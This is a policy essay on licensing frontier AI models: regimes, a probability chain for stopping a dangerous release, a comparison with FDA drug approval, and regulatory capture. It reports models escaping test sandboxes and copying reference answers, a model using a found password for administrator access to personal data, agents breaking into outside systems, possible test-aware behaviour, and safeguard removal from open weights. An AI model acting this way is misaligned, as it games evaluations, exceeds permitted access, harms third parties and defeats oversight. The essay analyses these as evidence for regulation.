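# Does licensing frontier AI prevent a catastrophic release? Regulatory capture, enforcement capacity and the case for imperfect regimes

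## What a frontier AI licence is meant to prevent

A frontier AI licence is a government permission that a company must obtain before it releases one of the most capable AI models of its day. Aircraft makers, drug companies, power generators and banks already need similar permissions. The case for licensing AI rests on the fear that some future model will help people kill on a very large scale, or cause such harm itself, and that a fine or a lawsuit would then come too late. In practice, a licence may prevent the release of a dangerous model, or it may do little more than approve releases that would have gone ahead anyway. The public would find it hard to tell which is happening, because in both cases it sees an agency that runs tests and issues approvals.

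### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term by danger as well as capability, as highly capable models that *could* have abilities posing severe risks to public safety. The definition includes "could" because nobody can reliably predict which model will turn out to be dangerous, and the rules are meant to apply before anyone knows.

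A release is *catastrophic* if it leads to mass death or comparable, largely irreversible harm. Releasing a model means giving people access to it or publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. For example, a company might release a model that can guide a non-expert through making a new pathogen, and someone might follow that guidance and start an epidemic that kills millions. Regulators can't know what will happen after a release when they make their decision, so they have to rely on what the model does in tests.

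A *licence*, or approval regulation, requires testing and lets a regulator forbid an activity until the regulator is satisfied with the results. For example, a drug company may not sell a medicine until officials accept its trial data. The regime is a *strict gate* if nobody may release a covered model without prior approval. "Strict" describes the rule, not the outcome, so a dangerous model may still get through because the tests missed something or because the rules never applied to it.

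A *leaky regime* is designed to detect, deter or correct some dangerous models, with the understanding that others will get through. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, New York's law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A smaller firm could build a dangerous model without having to report any incidents to the state.

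*Residual risk* is the chance of catastrophe that remains with the regime in operation. If, hypothetically, a decade without rules carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic release and a decade with a licence carries 6 per cent, the residual risk is 6 per cent. The licence substantially reduces the danger but does not remove it.

*Regulatory capture* is industry influence that leads a regulator to put companies' interests above the public's. For example, an examiner who hopes for a job at an AI company might approve that company's model against the evidence. *Enforcement capacity* is the staff, money, technical skill, access and legal power a regulator has to find and stop violations. An agency with a clear right to inspect models still has very little enforcement capacity if nobody on its staff can judge a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

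### Why release matters

A company that offers a model through a website keeps the weights on servers it controls and can switch the service off. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic could comply because it still controlled access to the models.

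Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot shut it down, because other people have copies. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and shared only with researchers who applied for it. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. A Stanford team then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA into Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT. The team later took Alpaca offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for rebuilding it stayed public.

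Safeguards do not survive the publication of a model's weights either. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that direct access to weights lets people remove content filters and similar protections, though it granted that people may get round these in closed models too. An article in Tech Policy Press reported that removal takes minutes in some cases, and described a researcher who asked a stripped Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. The anecdote shows only that the model no longer refused, and making a virus takes far more than an answer. Still, a regulator who licenses published weights would have to test the stripped version, since that is the one a malicious user will run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding on openness in tiers, so that developers share more capable models only as they demonstrate safety.

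Hosted access lets a developer react to misuse, but the reaction may be too late. Closing a user's account does not take back steps for making a pathogen that the user has already copied. Common Dreams' opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all presuppose a harm that somebody can pay for afterwards, which a catastrophe is not, and concludes that only regulation beforehand works. That goes slightly too far, because the prospect of liability can make a company careful in advance. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so the deterrent stops growing once the possible harm exceeds the company's assets, as a catastrophe's could.

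Anderljung and colleagues found that rivals commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one to two years, even when the original developer kept the weights to itself. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, in November 2020, and an outside group published a similarly capable model two years later. Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples may not be typical. If they are close to typical, refusing a licence mostly delays the release of a capability, unless the same rule also binds the next developer to reach it.

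### What a government can license

The word "licence" covers several different permissions. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish development from deployment, and note that at either stage a government could license the activity or the company that carries it out. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, adds licences for hardware. In Smith's example, Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI's computing power, would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a frontier model there and another to offer the finished model to customers.

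These licences prevent different things. A data-centre licence can require security before there is any model to steal. A training-run licence can stop a dangerous model from being built, but officials must decide with the least information because there is no finished model to test. A release licence lets them examine the finished model, but by then an intruder can steal the weights, and the company's own staff may have been using the model for months. A developer licence works through the threat of withdrawal, which applies to everything the company does.

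Smith also describes mixed forms, such as a single release licence that the regulator grants only if the developer trained the model securely. Permission at the development stage is rarer in other industries, but Anderljung and colleagues cite the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States and the federal programme that registers and inspects holders of dangerous pathogens.

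A licence that applies only at release does not cover a system still being tested, and this gap has become a more practical concern. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, records that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human direction, broke out of test environments and got into government systems that year.

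### How the proposal developed

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, alongside the AI researcher Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records Senator Lindsey Graham comparing AI with nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence from a commission. When asked whether AI tools should need a licence too, Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." He proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence, along with tests that a model must pass before deployment and audits by independent experts. He had in mind far more powerful systems than those of 2023. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for medicines, and an agency able to recall products afterwards. Montgomery wanted to regulate particular uses of AI and doubted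 that a new agency was needed.

Anderljung and colleagues, who cite that hearing, developed the idea further, with similar qualifications. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and feared that it would overburden developers of the models then on the market. Their contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some prospective licence-holders helped design the proposal from the start.

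In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a legislative outline for licensing. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, companies would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit them. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes a proposal by four other senators for federal oversight of hardware, development and deployment, for the very largest models only. The consultancy Gladstone AI went further and recommended a ban on publishing the weights of advanced models, with prison as a possible penalty, according to The Decoder.

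The mood had changed by May 2025, when Altman gave Senate testimony that Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his appearance two years before. Hawley and Blumenthal carried on with a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it covered any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and required the developer to submit the model to the Department of Energy for testing. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) put the penalty for deploying a model without taking part at $1 million a day.

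The calls returned in 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, and the heads of several AI companies asked for a slower pace. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported on 22 September. Much of what American legislators and companies then put on the table was, however, weaker than a licence. It was a power to stop a model in an emergency:

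- The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". In the account given by WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the licences in this bill go to the independent organisations that assess AI companies.
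- Anthropic's draft bill of October would make the Commerce Department ask a federal judge, CNA reported. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A think-tank lawyer quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.
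- A California state report of November reverses the order. Officials could halt a model at once and the courts would review the halt afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendation has no legal force unless legislators act on it.

Under a licensing regime, a developer cannot release a model until the government approves it, whereas under an emergency power, the developer can release it unless officials discover the danger and prove it in time.

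A federal licensing statute is unlikely to become law. Trump has suggested he would not sign new AI rules, according to the Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects to be hard without weakening the rules. Meanwhile, the administration has its own unpublished review of models, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a "de facto" licensing system.

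### From disclosure to a ban

Licensing is one of several regimes a government can choose, and the clearest difference between them is who has to act and who can refuse.

| Regime | Who must act | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes its safety plans and reports incidents | Nobody |
| Audit | The developer opens its models and records to an outside assessor | Nobody; the assessor can only report |
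| Supervision | Officials watch the company continuously and demand information | The supervisor, by ordering changes once it finds a problem |
| Licence | The developer applies, submits to tests and waits | The regulator, before the activity starts |
| Ban | Officials look for violators | The legislature, which has refused everyone in advance |

California's frontier AI law requires disclosure, and Illinois's also requires an audit. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would create a regulator to enforce continuing duties on frontier companies. That plan, described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), is closest to supervision. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 is a ban, and would permanently forbid companies to develop or deploy "superintelligence". Real laws mix these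 forms, and any of the first three can include an emergency power to halt a model.

### Discretion and capacity

Moving from disclosure towards a licence creates two difficulties. One is that officials gain discretion. A company gains little by cultivating an official who only files its documents, but if that official can hold back a product, the company has a strong reason to influence the tests, the thresholds and the choice of people who apply them. There was a hint of this at the 2023 hearing, where Altman offered to send the senators a longer list of dangerous capabilities worth testing for. When Senator John Kennedy asked who would be qualified to run a licensing agency, Altman offered to recommend people. This was not capture, since the senators had asked and the industry did know more than anyone else about its models. But Blumenthal and Hawley saw where it could lead, and in their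 outline they called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff.

The other difficulty is that a more ambitious aim takes more capacity to achieve. A disclosure law achieves its aim if companies post accurate documents on time. A strict licensing regime is meant to stop any dangerous model within its scope from getting out, so its officials must know which models exist, test them competently, finish before the results are out of date and be able to stop a company that ignores them. At the hearing, Senator Christopher Coons said that existing regulators already lacked sufficient resources and many of the legal powers they needed. Smith lists what a licensing body would need, including in-house specialists and its own computing power, and suspects that speed may matter most. Britain's AI Security Institute is a well-regarded testing body, but the Commons committee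 points out that it is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to their models.

Lack of capacity can also lead to capture. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise falls behind the companies in knowledge, which makes capture more likely and enforcement weaker.

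## How approval before release stops a dangerous model, and where it fails

Suppose a company trains a model that could help a small group start an epidemic, and nobody at the company knows it. A strict gate stops that model only if five things happen in order:

1. The model falls within the rules.
2. The regulator learns that it exists.
3. Tests reveal the danger.
4. The regulator refuses the licence.
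5. The refusal holds, so that nobody obtains the model, or another just as dangerous, for as long as the refusal is meant to protect the public.

One failure is enough to let the model out, however well the other four steps went. The chance of stopping it is therefore a product:

P(stopped) = P(covered) × P(known, if covered) × P(danger found, if known) × P(refused, if found) × P(holds, if refused)

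Each factor after the first is conditional on the steps before it, so the multiplication is exact even if the steps are not independent. But this also makes the factors easy to misjudge. The third, for example, is the chance that tests catch the danger in a model that the regulator knows about but nobody yet understands. An official who estimated it from tests on models with well-known faults would set it too high.

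Nobody has measured these chances for AI, so the figures are invented: 0.9 that the rules cover the model, 0.95 that the regulator knows about it, 0.7 that the tests detect the danger, 0.8 that the regulator then refuses approval, and 0.95 that the refusal holds. Each chance is fairly high, but multiplied together they give only about a 0.45 chance of stopping the model, so it is more likely to get out than not.

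| Step | Chance of success | Overall chance if this step alone never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model falls within the rules | 0.9 | 51% |
| Regulator learns of it | 0.95 | 48% |
| Tests reveal the danger | 0.7 | 65% |
| Regulator refuses | 0.8 | 57% |
| Refusal holds | 0.95 | 48% |

A small improvement at one step raises the overall chance of stopping a dangerous model by the size of that improvement multiplied by the other four steps' probabilities. One percentage point in testing adds about 0.65 of a point overall, while a point at either of the 0.95 steps adds 0.48. That is a reason to improve testing first, though not a decisive one, because a point may be much easier to gain at another step. For example, a legislature can widen coverage by amending a sentence of law, whereas better testing depends on scientific progress. Even with flawless tests, approval would stop only 65 per cent of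 dangerous models. To stop 95 per cent, each of the five steps would have to work about 99 times in 100.

A company that expects a hard test may find and fix a danger before it applies. The calculation leaves out this benefit because the regulator then has nothing to refuse. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe this effect in medicines. The regulator probably has a stricter standard for letting a drug onto the market than the company does, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. A company with more drugs on the way also has good reason to keep the regulator's trust. An AI developer that launches a new flagship model every few months would have the same reason, so 45 per cent may understate what a gate with these numbers achieves.

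### Why approval works for drugs

Carpenter and Ezell mainly ask whether frontier AI meets the conditions that make approval workable at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States. They see approval regulation as a combination of testing and a veto. The FDA can tell companies how to run their trials because the companies need the results to win approval. This depends on facts about the drug industry that people calling for "an FDA for AI" tend to take for granted.

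| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A particular molecule | A model that its developer and its users can alter |
| Identifiable firm | The company that sponsors the application | A few famous developers, and an uncertain number of smaller firms and of companies that build on their models |
| Measurable risk | Familiar harms, with statistics from large trials | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
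| Observable testing | Registered trials, with outside scientists and hospitals taking part | Tests that developers run largely in private and document unevenly |
| Observable development | Few ways to sell a medicine unnoticed | Very large training runs are visible to data-centre operators; smaller ones may not be |
| Enforceability | A known firm that officials can punish | Developers abroad, and copies that nobody can recall |

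Much of the FDA's reach comes from people outside the agency. Researchers must register a drug with the FDA before they study it in people. Funders and clinics know about the trial, statisticians help design it, and insurers want to see the product on an approved list before they pay. Anyone trying to develop and market a new medicine in secret would have to avoid all of them. Carpenter and Ezell mention exceptions, such as nutritional supplements and home-grown cannabis, but these are at the edge of the market.

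The risks of drugs are also familiar. Many drugs strain the liver, so reviewers know to look there, and they have decades of data on how often damage occurs and how bad it gets. A trial gives the same molecule to enough patients for ordinary statistics to apply, but there is no comparable sample of AI-assisted epidemics.

The American system of drug approval took decades to build. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect products and remove them once they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works became compulsory only in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell say they are not proving that approval is impossible for AI, and they expect regulators to learn from lighter rules in ways that could later inform a stricter regime. They also recognize that learning slowly is risky, because there may be no second attempt if the worst risks arrive early.

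### Whether the rules cover the model

Legislators need a criterion for identifying dangerous models before anyone has tested them, and most have chosen the amount of computation used in training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes two thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26 operations.

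Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, show that these thresholds can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, which puts it above the European threshold. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 and falls below it. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, and the original GPT-4 scores 126. The 2025 bill by Hawley and Blumenthal set its threshold at 10^26. Epoch puts Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, well above that and GPT-5 below it, so the bill would have covered Grok 4 and missed GPT-5, which has a slightly higher score. Epoch labels its figures for those two models speculative, and a regulator could ask the companies for the real ones. But better figures wouldn't fix the problem, because developers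 keep getting more capability out of each operation.

Caputo adds that the count of training compute misleads because companies now get some of their gains by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, and it is far from clear that a rule about training covers that. As a fallback, the European Commission can designate a model by its capabilities, however much compute its training used. Caputo suspects that in practice this relies on officials being able to watch a handful of well-known companies.

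A regulator must also decide what counts as one model. A developer or a customer can retrain an approved model on new material, or connect it to tools and software that let it do more, and either change can make it more or less dangerous. A regulator that requires a new application for every change will be overwhelmed with applications, but one that ignores changes may find that its approval no longer matches the model in use. The releases of November 2026 included an example. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to customers it has vetted. Licensing Mythos would be a different decision from licensing Fable, even though the weights may be identical.

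Some dangerous systems fall outside licensing by design. Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from their definition of frontier AI, such as a drug-discovery system that proposed over 40,000 toxic molecules when researchers asked for them. They think other laws should deal with such systems, which is sensible if those laws exist. For a flagship chatbot from a large American company, 0.9 is a fair guess at coverage, and perhaps a low one, but it is much too high for a cheap model that somebody has since improved.

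### Whether the regulator knows

Big developers announce their models because they want customers, so a regulator can mostly learn about those models without searching for them. For other developers, Carpenter and Ezell put some hope in data centres. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power, electricity and money that the operator of the data centre can notice it, and a regulator can require operators to report it.

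Recent experience with export controls suggests that a duty to report training runs would be hard to enforce. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, a much blunter measure than a duty to report. Yet a White House official accused Moonshot of training its later model Kimi K3 on barred chips, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, and Moonshot had not responded. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* calls it an open secret that Chinese companies rented computing power in other Asian countries, a practice Washington has since restricted. If a government struggles to track chips, which are physical objects from very few suppliers, it shouldn't expect to hear about every training run that uses them.

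A regulator's knowledge can also be partial. Carpenter and Ezell describe one regulator who knows about the developer but not all of its tests, and another who knows about the original model but not a modified version. In both cases the file looks complete to the official reading it. The number of officials a regulator has and what they may demand to see make a large difference here and in the testing that follows.

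### What tests can reveal

Officials deciding whether to approve a frontier model can't be sure they have a complete list of what might go wrong, let alone estimate how likely each harm is. With a drug, they would have a list and a fair idea of how often each harm occurs. The usual way to test a model is red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to make it do harm, and it is best at finding harms that somebody has already thought of. Financial supervisors had the same problem before the 2008 crisis. Their stress tests, Carpenter and Ezell point out, never included a severe enough fall in house prices.

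Our imagined model is an easier case because testers do think about epidemics, but they may still get the wrong answer. The model may have met the test questions during training, in which case its score wouldn't measure what it can work out for itself. Or it may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell cite research raising the concern that training could encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. A regulator should worry most about this error, because it would let the model that most needed stopping pass.

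A model's test score can be a poor measure of its ability. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Frontier Security tested Kimi K3's cyber defence skills in what was meant to be a closed environment. The model got onto the internet, looked up the reference solutions and submitted them, Business Standard reported. It harmed nobody, and the firm noticed. The error made the model look more skilled than it was, which is safer for a regulator than underestimating its skill. A model that concealed a skill would produce the opposite error, and testers would have less reason to go back and check.

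Better methods may raise the 0.7. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, or watch it for longer in a realistic setting, and combining methods should catch more than any one alone. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute published technical guidance on gaps in evaluation in October 2026, so the testers evidently think evaluation still needs work.

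Examiners also have to work quickly. Four companies released eight models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's list. Seven of the eight came from American companies and would presumably have needed an American licence. An agency that took a month over each model would need to run several examinations at once and would constantly be tempted to shorten them.

### From a finding to a refusal

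A test might show that a model gave useful advice on four of the seven stages checked, but it will rarely show that the model will cause an epidemic, so an official has to decide whether that much help is too much. A drug reviewer can weigh a known rate of liver failure against a known number of patients helped. For catastrophic AI risks, there is no agreed test result at which a model should be refused. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the most restrictive response whenever somebody can imagine the end of the world, since no capable model would ever pass by that standard. Officials therefore have a lot of room for judgment, and industry influence can push that judgment towards approval.

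A regulator who is reluctant to refuse a model will often look for a compromise, and the obvious one is to approve it now on condition that the company does more work later. Drug regulators do this routinely. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, or 31 per cent, though some of the others may have been under way. Yet the FDA is about as well placed as any regulator could be to insist, because it knows who made the promise and will be judging that company's next drug.

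Five years is several generations of AI models. A promise to study biological misuse after release would be of little use if the company took that long to keep it. If the company had published the weights in the meantime, the regulator could no longer withdraw the product, whatever the study showed. Conditions that the company must meet before release, such as removing an ability or restricting who gets access, are much closer to a real refusal, so they should be counted in the 0.8, unlike most conditions that apply after release.

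### Whether the refusal holds

Even if the company obeys a regulator's refusal, the protection lasts only until someone else publishes an equivalent model. How long that takes depends largely on how far behind other developers are.

The latest measurement comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score on a common capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

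Other estimates of the lag vary. Epoch AI's own index showed an average of four months for the first part of 2026, while an earlier Epoch AI estimate was three. The US standards agency judged in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited an analyst's finding that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3 per cent on one popular benchmark, a difference in scores that doesn't translate into months. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the gap might widen to nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. A fair estimate seems to be two to nine months, with the most recent direct measurement towards the lower end.

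These measures track general ability, but licences exist because of particular dangerous abilities, where the lag can be much longer. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, examined Kimi K3's skill at cyberattacks. It scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). On Raschka's general measure, the same model was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. This doesn't make open models harmless, since next year's may well match what this year's closed ones can do. But a regulator who wants to know how much time a refusal gains should measure the lag in the ability that led to the refusal.

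The Kimi K3 episode also shows the limits of jurisdiction. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and published the weights on 26 July, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is dated 23 July. Two governments therefore quickly tested a foreign model and published a result before the weights were out, but they could have done very little if the result had been terrible.

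David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, saw the release as an argument against requiring approval at all. News Anyway quotes him as warning that "the rest of the world won't play by America's rules" if the country bogs itself down. He has a point, but Carpenter and Ezell note that European countries, whose drug rules used to be weaker than those of the United States, moved over time towards the American standard and by many accounts beyond it. AI may not follow this pattern, because a foreign drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell to Americans, whereas a foreign developer who publishes weights can reach them without approval. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that France's Mistral and China's Moonshot both released new open weights in November.

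A refusal may still delay other developers for longer than the measured lag suggests. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones. If followers catch up largely this way, a refusal would slow them, because they could not copy a model that never went on sale. Raschka also measures the lag from the date a proprietary model becomes public, and he notes that companies may have reached the same level earlier in private. Nobody knows how much these two effects add to the delay.

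A model that is refused release can also be stolen. Hardly anyone would want to steal a drug that failed its trials, but a refused model is a set of files that the company has good reason to keep, and some governments and criminals would value it because of the dangers the regulator found. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new flagship model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, according to its filing for a share offering, which UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month* describes. In October 2026 the company confirmed that an intruder had got into some of its business systems through another firm's software. Its statement that the intruder had not reached any model weights, reported in Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026), is reassuring but covers only one attack on one company.

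The figure of 0.95 is generous for this step. It would be about right if the refusal only had to last a few weeks, say while software companies repaired flaws that the model could exploit. If the refusal had to keep the capability from the public for two years, and only one country refused, the figure would be much lower and could easily become the lowest in the chain.

### Harm before release

The formula gives the chance of stopping a release, but in July 2026 AI models did harm without a release. OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests. Business Standard reports that the models in this year's escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were either unreleased or running with deliberately lowered safeguards. A company licensed to release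 the ordinary version of a model could still have run it with the safeguards lowered.

Anthropic went on to search about 481 million transcripts, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It found four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. According to the share-offering filing, the test environment had stayed connected to the internet because of an error, and the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The filing also describes a session in which an early version of a model, faced with a task that it could not complete, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator rights in a third party's system, where it reached somebody's personal data. Anthropic said that it had found no sign of the models trying to evade human oversight, according to UA.News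 and Таралеж's *Anthropic повече от месец е спряла обучението на нов модел*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters.

None of these incidents came near a catastrophe, but they do show a limit on what any release gate can do. If a tenth of the danger from frontier models arises before release, a gate that never failed would remove at most nine tenths of it. The incidents also happened during safety-relevant testing, which a licence makes compulsory. A regime that requires more tests of dangerous abilities will create more occasions for such accidents unless it also sets rules for where and how companies run the tests. A licence for training runs or data centres, which Carpenter and Ezell also consider, would at least apply earlier.

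### Telling a working gate from an apparent one

Outsiders can't observe the five probabilities, but they can observe what the regulator does. They can first check whether it ever refuses an application or imposes a condition that burdens a company. A regulator that approves everything may still be useful, since companies may be fixing their models before they apply. In that case there should be evidence of the fixes, such as launches delayed after a bad test result or abilities that a developer removed before applying. If there are no refusals, conditions or changes of this kind, the approval requirement most likely has no effect.

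It also matters who checks the tests. In the American review set up by executive order in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the review has the position or the expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Independent retests of this kind would show how often the first result was wrong, and they are the only way to replace the invented 0.7 with a measured one.

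Publishing outcomes lets everyone else do such checking. Some details have to stay secret, because a full account of what a model can do with a pathogen would be dangerous. A regulator can still publish which model it tested, for what kind of danger, roughly how the model did and what the regulator decided. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that governments can release scores without revealing those details.

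The sign of a working approval system that is hardest to fake is a match between decisions and measured danger. Anyone with the test results and the regulator's decisions could check whether the more dangerous models got refusals and tighter conditions. In the cyber tests of July 2026, one model scored 32 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76. A regulator that gave the same unconditional approval to a model at each level would need a very good explanation. If the explanation was the applicant's size, the tests would have no real effect on its decisions.

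## How a licensing body comes to serve the companies it licenses

An examiner can approve a dangerous model without taking a bribe. The company may have submitted only its favourable results, the examiner may hope to work there one day, or the examiner may have come to see risk as the company's engineers do. Scholars have described all three routes to capture, and each calls for a different remedy.

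### Companies that ask for regulation

George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Companies want to use the state's power to coerce people, which they lack themselves. Stigler listed four things they seek from the state: subsidies, curbs on substitute products, help in fixing prices, and control over who may enter the market. Control of entry is often worth more to a company than a subsidy, which it soon has to share with newcomers. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

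Stigler argues that voters tolerate this because the gains go to a few firms while each voter loses little. A rule worth millions to those firms may cost each voter a few dollars, which is too little to make it worth finding out about.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from railways but were much less of a threat on long hauls. If railways influenced the limits, states with short rail hauls should have had the lowest ones, and Stigler found that they did. Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

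Stigler's evidence on licensing was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large and concentrated in cities, but across 11 occupations more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman held a less absolute version of the theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepted that drug testing and bank safety rules may benefit the public on balance while burdening small firms more than large ones.

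Sam Altman's call for licensing in 2023 fits Stigler's theory, since OpenAI could afford a compliance department and a start-up might not be able to. It fits a sincere fear of catastrophe just as well. We can't tell from his testimony which motive he had, and he may have had both.

### Regulators who depend on the company's information

Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988) models capture as a problem of hidden evidence. The model has a firm, an agency that investigates it, and a Congress that relies on the agency. The firm's costs are either low or high, and at first only the firm knows which. The agency finds out with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing. It cannot invent evidence, but it can suppress what it has found and tell Congress it found nothing. A low-cost firm earns more when Congress doesn't know its costs, so it will pay the agency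 to keep quiet.

Laffont and Tirole mention rewards other than money that an industry can offer its regulators, including future jobs, friendships, and a willingness to refrain from criticising the agency in public. They quote a former assistant secretary of defence as saying that a military officer who takes too strong a hand in overseeing contractors may spoil his chance of a second career.

Such favours are an inefficient way to pay someone. In the model, a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ stands for legal risk, awkwardness and the trouble of organising it. If silence is worth *A* to the firm, the most that the agency can get is therefore

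A / (1 + λ)

Suppose a launch is worth $1 billion to a company and λ is 3. The company could offer favours worth up to $250 million to the officials who might stop it. Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for what it finds, or by raising λ with ethics laws. Laffont and Tirole's main result is that the best organisational response to the threat of capture is to reduce *A*, the interest groups' stake in the agency's decisions.

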